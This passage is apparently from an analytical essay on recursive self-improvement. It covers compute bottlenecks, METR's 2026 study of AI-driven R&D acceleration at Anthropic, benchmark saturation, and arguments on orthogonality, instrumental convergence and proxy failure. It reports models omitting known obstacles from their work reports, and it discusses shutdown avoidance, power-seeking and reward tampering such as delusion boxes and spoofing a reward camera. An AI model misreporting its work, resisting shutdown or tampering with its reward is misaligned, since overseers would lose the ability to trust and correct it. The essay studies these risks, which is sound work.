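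Critics can reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count, and that better algorithms don't increase their number. Davidson answers that progress didn't slow over the past decade, even though the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. This is good evidence against a strict bottleneck but weaker evidence against a mild one, because the leading laboratories were also hiring quickly, and the extra staff may have partly made up for the shortage.

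A reader's comment on the Alignment Forum version of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* applies the same formula to imaginary AI companies that have their present staff but whose only computing power is one person with an abacus. With a strongly negative ρ, the formula implies that modern chips could speed up their research only about fourfold, which is absurd. The example shows that the formula can fail badly over such a large range, but not whether it overestimates or underestimates the speedup when labor grows instead of computing power.

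Davidson's best guess for ρ is between −0.2 and 0. At those values, scarce computing power would do little to slow the early stages of an explosion but could stop it later. He puts the chance of a software-only explosion at 10% to 40%, defining one as software improvements that, within a year and without new hardware, have the same effect as at least a 100,000-fold increase in the computing power used for training. He describes the essay as a rough research note.

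Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well research labor and computing power replace each other, known as their elasticity of substitution, at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Computing had become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so they looked at how strongly the companies shifted towards it. If the elasticity is above 1, abundant labor can make up for scarce computing power, but if it is below 1, computing power eventually becomes the limit.

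When Whitfill and Wu counted computing power directly, the elasticity was 2.58. When they instead counted the number of near-frontier experiments that computing power could run, the elasticity was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without extra experiments. An explosion would then require each discovery to make later ones so much easier that human researchers alone could set it off, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

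The data are not enough to determine which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always one third of the computing used for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. An error in the assumed ratio would cancel out of the calculation if the true ratio stayed constant, but not if it changed over the decade.

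The estimated returns of 1.2 to 1.9 also depend on this question. If computing power accounts for two thirds of the response of research output to its inputs and labor for one third, increasing AI labor alone has a third of the effect of increasing both. The returns then fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, too low for acceleration. An automated summary of Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) reports a similar threefold reduction. In an online discussion, Whitfill also said that the elasticity might fall over time, in which case an explosion could start and then fizzle out.

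The supply of chips can grow. More capable AI can earn more money, which its owners can spend on more chips. This loop would relieve the shortage, but it depends on factories and power stations, so it runs much more slowly than one that only changes software.

### Six ceilings and four phases

However fast the loop runs, it can stop at several different levels. Ord distinguishes six ceilings:

- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner has to run experiments, can lose an unbalanced game and can't predict everything.
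- **Intelligence per unit of resources.** The solar system has one star, and expansion to others would be slow.
- **The type of hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- **The type of algorithm.** The best possible neural network may make much poorer use of the same chips than some other design would.
- **Training data.** Records of some skills, especially those that people can't put into words, may be too thin to learn from.
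- **The starting system.** The first AI in the series may have flaws that stop the process before it reaches any of the other ceilings.

Step 3 is true only if the process reaches the first ceiling or comes close enough to it. Ord notes that people sometimes assume this without saying so and then describe the resulting system as perfectly rational. A series that stopped at the best possible neural network could be much more capable than any human and still be far from the best policy for most problems. Two series could also stop at different levels.

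A process can also slow down well before it reaches a ceiling because some parts of the work have run out of improvements. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". Suppose two procedures each use half the computing power needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the computing power for that procedure to zero, training would still need half as much as before. Progress would then stall until AI learned to improve the other procedure.

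Ord thinks an explosion could plausibly go through several phases. At first, human researchers produce exponential growth. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the generation time reaches its floor, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate. Finally, growth slows as the system approaches a ceiling. In the example with a one-month floor, the second phase ends after about nine years. If the ceiling were a million times the starting level, the system would get close to it only four or five years later.

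### Four routes and seven frictions

RSI may not be the only way to get from AGI to superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues describe three other routes, which could all happen at the same time and reinforce one another. Developers could keep increasing computing power, data and the size of models. Someone could discover a new kind of algorithm. Large groups of AI systems could also divide work and achieve what none could achieve alone, as people do in companies and universities.

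The first of these is the easiest to forecast. Over the past decade, computing power per dollar has multiplied by about 1.5 each year, spending by 2.5 and the efficiency of algorithms by 3. Rounded down, the combined gain is tenfold each year, or ten-billion-fold over a decade. Genewein and colleagues warn that nobody knows how this translates into capability. Capability would grow linearly if each tenfold increase added the same amount, and exponentially if it rose in proportion to computing power.

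They also list seven frictions and possible remedies for each. Several of the frictions correspond to quantities in the growth equations. Research may get harder as a field matures, which β describes, although better AI might choose its experiments more carefully. Money, energy and chips may run short, which would limit C, although AI could earn some of the money and use the chips more efficiently.

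Three more obstacles could limit how far the loop goes. Developers may run out of good training data, though simulations and data from AI systems' own activity might replace it. Large neural networks may be the wrong approach, but AI could still help find a better one. Current systems also learn mostly from human concepts and may be unable to form new ones. Genewein and colleagues argue that even then, many systems working together could go far beyond what one can do, and that learning directly from experience might let systems form new concepts.

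The sixth friction is that improvement needs a test of general ability that still works when the system is better than its human judges. AI can help write and run such tests, but nobody yet knows how to make them general and safe. This problem may be harder to overcome than a shortage of chips. As the earlier example of the unreliable checker showed, a test that was good enough for a weaker system can fail for a stronger one. More computing power would then only speed up the search for ways to score well on a bad test.

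The last friction is a deliberate slowdown, perhaps after an accident or a political backlash. It could lengthen the generation time even if the technology allowed a shorter one. Competition between companies and countries would work against it. Genewein and colleagues consider the size of all seven frictions an open question, and conclude that RSI could explode, fizzle out or do anything in between.

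### Is accelerating growth only an assumption?

The philosopher David Thorstad objected in 2024 that arguments for a singularity assume sustained accelerating growth without showing that it would happen. Genewein and colleagues cite him when they call sustained hyperbolic growth (the r = 1.2 column) a strong assumption. They add that growth in finite natural systems usually slows long before a singularity.

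This is a sound objection to a singularity. The infinite entry in the first table follows from assuming that r stays at 1.2 forever, and no measurement over a limited range can show that it will. The evidence that ideas get harder to find is also much better than the evidence that AI labor would outweigh this effect. Ord's result makes the assumption even stronger, since generation time must also shrink towards zero.

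The objection is weaker against the idea of an intelligence explosion in the sense of very rapid growth. If a ceiling had stopped the system with r = 1.2 after four years, it would have reached 3,125, compared with 55 for the system with steady exponential growth. A model can be inaccurate about the final moments but accurate for a period that covers most of the increase in capability. Ord also notes that growth need not accelerate for long to be dangerous. If AI only made research ten times as fast and the speed then stayed constant, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace, and governments and safety researchers would have a tenth of the time to respond.

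Thorstad's objection partly applies to these weaker claims, because they also need evidence that AI can speed up research substantially and keep doing so for a while. The estimates of returns provide some evidence, but whether they fall above or below the threshold depends on how computing power is counted. A large but temporary acceleration is therefore plausible but unproven. Step 3 requires much more than such an acceleration, because even a very large gain might end at one of the lower ceilings.

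## How much of the loop exists in 2026?

In 2026 AI systems were already helping to build their successors, mostly as assistants to human researchers. The best outside evidence of how much they helped comes from METR, the non-profit behind the time-horizon measure. Its staff spent eleven weeks studying research and development at the AI company Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published on 5 November 2026, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speedup.

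### METR's study of Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training and computing power, staffing figures and internal forecasts. Its researchers also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true acceleration were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, and it limits the claim to well-specified tasks.

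The estimate depends on which models and benchmarks go into it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its model Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone would fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. The case for a lasting acceleration therefore depends partly on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test.

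METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without AI, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times the old pace.

Staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them, though METR saw signs that work done entirely by AI would soon matter more. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarized METR's view as being that AI alone can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model. So the self-improving system at Anthropic is still the whole company, including its human staff.

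METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data, new algorithms or computing power for training and experiments. It found no significant ones, but its view changed several times as it received more information, and it isn't confident in the conclusion. The finding is relevant to the dispute over whether research labor can make up for scarce computing power. If experiments were a strict limit, extra AI labor should have made little difference. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so economists can't use it to decide between the competing estimates.

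### Reasons for doubt

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the exact causes of the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks". METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. Its researchers saw the full evidence and still disagreed about how to interpret it.

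METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, but AI companies give it free access to their models. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. The sale could bias the evidence in either direction, since rapid progress attracts investors but also alarms regulators.

METR gives several reasons why it might have overestimated the acceleration. It may have given too little weight to causes other than AI, and the index favors tasks whose answers are easy to verify. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was a quarter higher than METR's baseline, an acceleration of 1.9 would shrink to about 1.5. The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates have risen further in recent months and the index has sometimes understated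 the growth of AI's real-world effects.

The second doubt about overestimation is the most awkward, because AI helps most with work that a computer can check. An index made up largely of such tasks could rise quickly while progress on everything else stayed much the same. Measurement is also getting harder as models improve, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* from METR's tests of public models later in November.

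The result changed some expert opinions. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. On the same day, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

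### Reports from inside the laboratories

Companies and their staff usually report larger effects than METR found. Anthropic wrote in June that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day into the company's shared software as in 2024, but that this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues disagree with his conclusion, estimated what the eightfold increase implies. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and found that a researcher's total output more than doubled in every standard economic model he tried. A simple formula shows why the assumption matters. If output is the square root of the product of code and other work, which weights the two equally, then eight times the code multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8. If half the new lines are padding, the real increase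 in code is fourfold and output only doubles.

Self-reports are harder to interpret. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated in informal Slack polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Its May 2026 survey of AI users had found a median self-reported gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, and METR suspects this is because they remembered its earlier research, in which people overestimated how much AI had helped them. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR had also criticized the company's staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

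Even if a company accurately reports a twelvefold gain, it could be moving only twice as fast overall. If researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments, as in one of the cases in the last section, doing the rest of their work 12 times as fast speeds up a project only about 1.8 times.

Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of the work AI directs. In September it said that Claude, under human supervision, "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so this is another case of a system helping to judge its own progress.

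OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a follow-up to a September report, estimated that agents working alone completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. By type of work, the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the software that serves models to users.

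OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If output is proportional to staff, a team would break even on that trade only if the agents made each remaining person about 1.7 times as productive. But the question was hypothetical, so the answers are better evidence of the researchers' enthusiasm than of their productivity.

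### OpenAI's "High" rating for self-improvement

OpenAI rates its models for dangerous capabilities, including the ability to speed up AI research. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, reports that none of its three models reached the "High" threshold for self-improvement. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI had released with that rating, while GPT-6.2 Sol fell short. This covers only released models, so an internal model may have met the threshold earlier.

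Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model rates "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. That is a demanding standard for a tool, but such an assistant doesn't choose the research program. Fully automated AI research belongs to the next level, "Critical", which OpenAI did not claim for self-improvement. The rating is therefore consistent with METR's account of AI as an assistant, although OpenAI was rating a model it had built and was about to sell.

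Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes another result from OpenAI's tests, in which both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. This matters for the loop because a researcher who delegates an experiment relies on the report. If the agent doesn't mention that half the data failed to load, the researcher may build the next experiment on a false result, or may check the agent's work and lose the time that delegating saved.

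### Is the feedback strong enough?

Three pieces of work suggested that the loop was weak, but all of them appeared before METR's study and could not take into account its data from inside Anthropic.

In July, Kirgis and colleagues published *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?*, which tested agents by "shadow evaluation". They took research questions from unpublished work intended for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so that the agents couldn't have read the answers. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering and wrote two papers. The researchers who had done the original work judged the papers and rejected both. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions gave a similar result.

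Two papers are a very small sample, and both laboratories have released stronger models since. The judges had also spent months on the same questions and may have preferred their own approach. But the experiment tested whether experts think a piece of research is worth having, which benchmark scores don't measure. The agents could write the code and run the experiments, but they didn't produce research that the judges thought was worth having.

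In the September paper discussed in the last section, Cunningham and colleagues estimated the feedback at 9%, about 60% of the 15% threshold. The technology writer Ramez Naam was more skeptical. In *Where's the "Intelligence Explosion"?*, also from September, he estimated that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to cause an explosion, which puts it at 10% to 20% of the required strength.

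METR's result does not necessarily refute either, because a loop can double the pace of progress without sustaining itself. Suppose growth in staff and chips would on its own raise a capability index by 10 points a year, and each point gained brings another half point because better AI speeds up research. The first 10 points bring 5 more, those bring 2.5, and so on, for a total of 20. Progress is twice as fast, but it would die away if staff and chips stopped growing. For the loop to continue by itself, each point would have to bring at least one more.

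In this simple model, the strength of the feedback equals the share of current progress that comes from AI. On METR's figures that share is 0.72 out of 1.9, or 38%, between the other two estimates. If the true acceleration were 1.3, at the low end of what METR considers plausible, the share would be 0.24 out of 1.3, or about 18%, close to Naam's figure. The three estimates measure different things, so the comparison is rough, but METR's findings are compatible with a loop well below the threshold.

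That is less reassuring than it sounds, because the stronger the feedback already is, the more any further increase speeds up progress. At a strength of 0.4 the loop multiplies progress by about 1.7, at 0.8 by 5 and at 0.9 by 10. Cunningham and colleagues found that the feedback was growing. Naam also read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, but in OpenAI's later figures, success on short tasks doubled between March and October. If the two sets of results are comparable, that part of the skeptical case is out of date.

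### What it has meant to "solve" an environment

If self-improvement leads towards solved environments, the tests AI systems have already mastered should show what that looks like. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5% or less. In July Claude Opus 5 scored about 30%, and in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%.

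Astra's two scores come from the same day and differ because of the software around the model. Astra got the lower score with the foundation's standard software, which runs every company's model the same way. It got the higher score with software that included features OpenAI designed to manage the information the model keeps in view during a game. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison between models, while OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" the test.

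Which score is right depends on what counts as the agent. A policy belongs to the whole system that acts, so 99.9% is the relevant score for what a company could do with Astra. The 62.7% score is a better guide to what the model would do in a new setting where nobody has adapted the software. The gap between the scores matters for the self-improvement loop because it shows how much a system can gain from changes to its software, without any change to the model, and agents can already make such changes themselves.

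A system that scored 99.9% still wouldn't have solved the games in the sense that poker is essentially solved. The poker researchers calculated how much their strategy could lose to the best possible opponent. A benchmark score is an average over a sample of tasks, and it doesn't limit how badly the system might do on a task outside the sample. KataGo would have scored very well on almost any test of Go that didn't include the trick that beat it.

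FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5%. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the set saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the strongest systems. Epoch had corrected the test in June after finding errors in 42% of the problems across all of FrontierMath.

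The proofs that laboratories announced in November, such as Anthropic's machine-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, go beyond any benchmark because no person knew the answers in advance. Mowshowitz also mentions a claimed Lean proof, obtained with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. If mathematicians confirm that the formal statements match the original problems, these proofs will be among the greatest achievements in the history of mathematics. They would still answer only particular questions, and no program can settle every mathematical question, for the same reason that no program can always tell whether another program will stop.

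### Why checkable tasks come first

In games, programming and formal mathematics, a computer can check results quickly. As the earlier self-training example showed, a reliable checker can pick out a model's occasional successes, which helps both during training and when the model is in use.

Long tasks benefit even more if each step can be checked. Suppose a project has 50 steps and the system gets each one right 98% of the time. If a single mistake ruins the project, the project succeeds 36% of the time. If a checker catches nine in ten mistakes and the system can retry those steps, the success rate rises to about 90%, even though the system itself is no better.

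Progress is also easier to measure in some skills than in others. Researchers can write a benchmark for any skill with clear answers, so progress there is visible within days of a model's release. Progress in choosing good research questions or running a company takes much longer to see, and could be faster or slower than the benchmarks suggest.

A task can be checkable and still be hard. Engineers can test the software that serves AI models to users, yet OpenAI's agents succeeded at writing it only a quarter of the time. This may be because such systems are large, or because they have requirements that the tests don't cover. Checkable tasks tend to be automated first, but this tendency is a poor guide to the order in which particular jobs will be automated.

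AI research tasks vary in how easily their results can be checked. A computer can check within minutes whether new code runs faster, and a laboratory can learn within weeks whether a training method lowers a model's error rate. There is no such test for which line of research will matter in two years, and the rejected NeurIPS papers suggest that agents were still weak at that kind of judgment in mid-2026. It is harder still to check whether a new model has the objective its makers intended, because a model that had learned what the testers wanted to see would probably also behave well in every test.

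## If an AI could achieve almost any goal, what would decide the outcome?

According to step 5 of the claim, once a system has effectively solved its environment, its objective decides what happens. Suppose a town must choose between two AI systems to run its water plant, one that aims at clean water and one that aims at clean readings on the plant's meters. Each day the operator has 20 possible actions, and the best action for the water is different from the best action for the readings.

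A weak system finds the best action for its objective on 10% of days and otherwise picks at random. Counting random picks, it takes its own best action on 14.5% of days and the other system's best action on 4.5%. Someone watching the plant would need several weeks to work out which system was running it, because the mistakes obscure the objective. If the system finds its best action 95% of the time, the figures become about 95% and 0.25%, and a day or two is enough. This stronger system achieves its objective almost every day, whether or not the town likes the result.

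Weak systems also have fewer options. If neither system can alter the meters, each can get clean readings only by cleaning the water, so both do the same useful work. Their behavior diverges only when the second system becomes able to alter them. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes a similar change in an agent whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. The agent might cooperate with people for as long as cooperation produced the most digits, then turn on them as soon as destroying them would produce more, so years of good conduct would be poor evidence about what it would do next.

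### Can any level of intelligence go with any goal?

Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, one the agent pursues for its own sake. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. In its weak form, the thesis is only about which agents are possible. For example, there could be a superintelligence that cared only about counting the grains of sand on one island. Bostrom allows a few exceptions, such as an agent with an urgent desire to be stupid, which would not stay intelligent for long.

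The mathematics of planning supports the weak form. In the Bellman equation, the goal is a set of numbers called rewards. If we reverse the sign of every reward, the same procedure works just as well and finds the policy that used to be the worst.

The best objection comes from moral philosophy. If there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully understood them would want to act on them, then a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover them and become good. Bostrom replies that an agent might be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral facts, or it might grasp them but have some other desire strong enough to override them. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on future Tuesdays. We may call this man irrational, but he could still plan brilliantly.

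Philosopher John Danaher's 2014 blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence*, published on Philosophical Disquisitions, observes that this defense relies on final goals that could be both stable and overwhelming. That possibility is enough to support a thesis about possible agents, but it means we can infer little from the weak form about the systems people will build. Bostrom himself notes that a combination can be logically possible without being easy to produce.

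The strong form holds that the methods developers actually use can produce highly capable systems with a very wide range of goals, and that more capability would not by itself correct a bad goal. *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a claim of this kind and adds that researchers find the resulting goals hard to predict or shape.

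One objection is that developers don't draw a goal at random from all the possible ones, because training affects goals as well as abilities. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that even imperfect training in reasonably well-chosen settings could reliably steer a capable learner away from monstrous goals. Bostrom thought in 2012 that it would be easier to build a machine that cared only about digits of pi than one with human-like values. That was plausible when people expected to write goals by hand, but it's less plausible for language models, which learn from huge amounts of human writing.

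Thorstad tested the point on an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumors to speed up its trials. When Thorstad proposed this plan to the language model GPT-4o, it refused and replied that its purpose was to save lives and reduce suffering. That's good evidence against the idea that a superintelligence would be too literal-minded to understand its instructions. It's much weaker evidence about motivation, because the model only had to describe the right action and was under no pressure to take a different one. The strong form is an empirical claim, so it can't be settled by philosophy or a conversation with a chatbot.

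### Why different goals might lead to similar behavior

Even if the objective decides the outcome, we can predict quite a lot without knowing it, according to *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008). A robot whose only goal is to win at chess can't win if someone unplugs it, so it has a reason to prevent that. More computing power would help it find better moves, so it has a reason to acquire some. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives" and expected them in any sufficiently advanced system unless its designers explicitly counteracted them.

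Bostrom calls his version the "instrumental convergence thesis". He lists five things that would help with a wide range of final goals: staying in existence, keeping the same goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. None of them is useful in every case. An agent might change its goals so that others could trust it to keep a bargain, or choose not to learn something because finding out would take too much effort. It might also have no use for distant resources until it could collect them with little effort.

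Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this argument into theorems. A small example shows how they work. An agent stands at a fork with three exits:

- One exit switches it off permanently.
- The left exit leads to room A, where it stays forever.
- The right exit leads to a second fork, where it chooses room B or room C and stays there forever.

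The agent is patient, so only its final state matters. Suppose the four final states (off, A, B and C) are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points per step in some order. There are 24 possible orders, and each state is worth the most in 6 of them. Switching off is therefore best in 6 orders, and staying on is best in the other 18 (going left in 6 and going right in 12).

The proof works by swapping rewards. Take any case in which switching off is best, and exchange the reward for "off" with the reward for room B. Going right is now best. Each starting case produces a different swapped case, so at least as many cases favor going right as favor switching off. In this sense, "most" reward functions favor keeping options open. Turner and colleagues prove that the same holds whenever the possible futures from one option contain a copy of those from another.

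They define the power of a state as how well an agent starting there could do, on average, across many reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [ V(s) − R(s) ]

V(s) is the best total reward available from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer affect. γ (gamma) is the discount factor, which sets how much each step's reward counts relative to the step before, and the fraction in front turns the total into a reward per step. If rewards are independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, being off has a power of ½. The fork before rooms B and C has a power of ⅔, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With 99 rooms to choose from, the fork's power would be 0.99.

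Turner and colleagues apply the result to Pac-Man. If the player is about to meet a ghost on the left, moving left ends the game in one fixed state, while other moves keep thousands of futures open. Most reward functions therefore favor survival, including many that have nothing to do with the game's real score. They also conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents who care about the distant future would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

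### What the counts leave out

The theorems have acknowledged limits. They cover only agents that act optimally in fully observable worlds with finitely many states. They also count reward functions without accounting for how likely each one is to be chosen, even though designers try to choose good ones.

Thorstad argues that the step from "power is useful to an AI" to "the AI will cause a catastrophe" needs much more support. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. To predict disaster from instrumental convergence, we would have to show that AI systems want power so much, and care so little about the people harmed, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. A theorem about avoiding shutdown doesn't show this, since an agent might stay switched on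 in order to save the whales.

He also objects to predicting behavior by counting states. Suppose we replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large set of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 21 of the 24 final states, it contains the best one in 21 out of 24 cases. By the earlier reasoning, most agents would go there voluntarily, and we could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. If we reply that a sensible agent would see all those states as much the same, we can no longer predict behavior by counting states.

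This objection defeats any attempt to read the counts as probabilities, but it is weaker against Omohundro's original argument, which doesn't depend on counting. A robot whose goal is to win at chess has the same reason to avoid Dreamland as to avoid being switched off, since it can't play chess in either case. The outcome depends on whether the system has an objective that requires it to keep acting in the world, and whether its goals include anything that would restrain it.

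In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires are random, and gives every possible course of history an independent random value. Given any two complete plans, the superintelligence is then equally likely to prefer either one. Gallow still finds biases towards plans that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires in many simple cases, and towards choices that allow more choices later.

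The last of these agrees with Turner and colleagues. If a different prize is available on each of ten days and taking one ends the game, an agent with random desires will pass up the first prize nine times in ten, because the best of the ten is usually a later one. But Gallow denies that this is a bias towards survival. Suppose an agent with random desires can stop safely or play Russian roulette, and gets the same choice again each time it survives. Other things being equal, it will probably play, because that is the only way to reach the later choices.

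Gallow concludes that instrumental reasoning alone gives weak support to the idea that catastrophe is the default, but his assumption that desires are random favors that conclusion. If each history's value is independent of the others', a world with twice as much steel is no better on average than any other. For an objective such as "make as many cars as possible", the world with more steel is usually better. Objectives with this kind of structure give a system much stronger reasons to gather resources than random ones do. Gallow is right that it takes empirical work to find out which kind future systems will have.

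Turner has also become more critical of the original framing. He told the podcast AXRP (2021) that maximizing an objective seemed an unnatural way to get the properties people want from an aligned AI. He later warned that the paper treats the reward function as the agent's goal, when in practice reward mostly adjusts a network during training, and the trained network may aim at something else or at nothing in particular. In 2022 he and Prasad Tadepalli published broader theorems that don't require optimal behavior. These theorems require only a "retargetable" process for picking the agent's behavior, meaning one in which changing some setting, such as the goal, would lead to different outcomes.

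### When a proxy leaves something out

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what people want, such as the meter readings at the water plant. Thorstad describes an agent that was supposed to water tomatoes and was rewarded for minimizing the number of dry ones it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head so that it saw none.

Proxies can also fail without any such trick, because they omit something. Suppose a system divides 10 units of resources between two goods, x and y. People value both, but the proxy counts only x. The system starts with 2 units in x and 8 in y, and moves units to x for as long as it can. The table shows how the true value changes if it is the sum of the square roots of x and y, or the sum of their natural logarithms.

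| x | y | √x + √y | ln x + ln y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.46 | −0.01 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | no lower limit |

A system that can move only three units produces the best possible division. Every further unit it moves makes people worse off, even though the proxy keeps rising. The proxy was incomplete from the start, but it did no harm until the system could move more than three units.

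How bad the final result is depends on whether people can be compensated for losing a good completely. With square roots, they can. Losing y lowers the value from 4.47 to 3.16, but 20 units of x alone would be exactly as good as 5 units of each, so a system that doubled the total resources could make up for eliminating y. With logarithms, no amount of x can compensate for having no y. If y falls to 0.01, people need 2,500 units of x to be as well off as before, and if it falls to a millionth, they need 25 million.

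Human values probably include some goods whose loss can be compensated, such as a favorite restaurant for most people, and others whose loss can't be, such as all breathable air. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2020) studies a general version of this problem. It gives conditions under which endlessly optimizing an incomplete proxy drives true value arbitrarily low, and finds that people can do better if they can keep updating the proxy.

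A rule that y must never fall below 1 would also limit the damage in the example, to 4.00 or 2.20. But designers can set such a minimum only for goods they have thought of, and a system with many new options may affect others.

### Would a system that rewards itself be harmless?

The operator of the water plant could get perfect readings by altering the meters. Researchers call it reward tampering when a system interferes with the process that supplies its reward. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau analyzed it in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), using idealized agents modeled on AIXI. They gave each agent a "delusion box", a device that lets it change its own sensory inputs.

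Three of their four agents use the box. One maximizes reward, another tries to reach a fixed goal, and the third tries to predict its observations correctly. All three can get a perfect result by controlling what they observe. The fourth agent seeks knowledge, and it doesn't use the box because observations it has made up itself teach it nothing about the world.

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne explained how ordinary learning might lead an agent to tamper with its reward. They imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent can't tell from past experience whether its reward depends on the state of the world or on whatever number the camera reads. It can find out by holding a piece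 of paper with a "1" on it in front of the camera.

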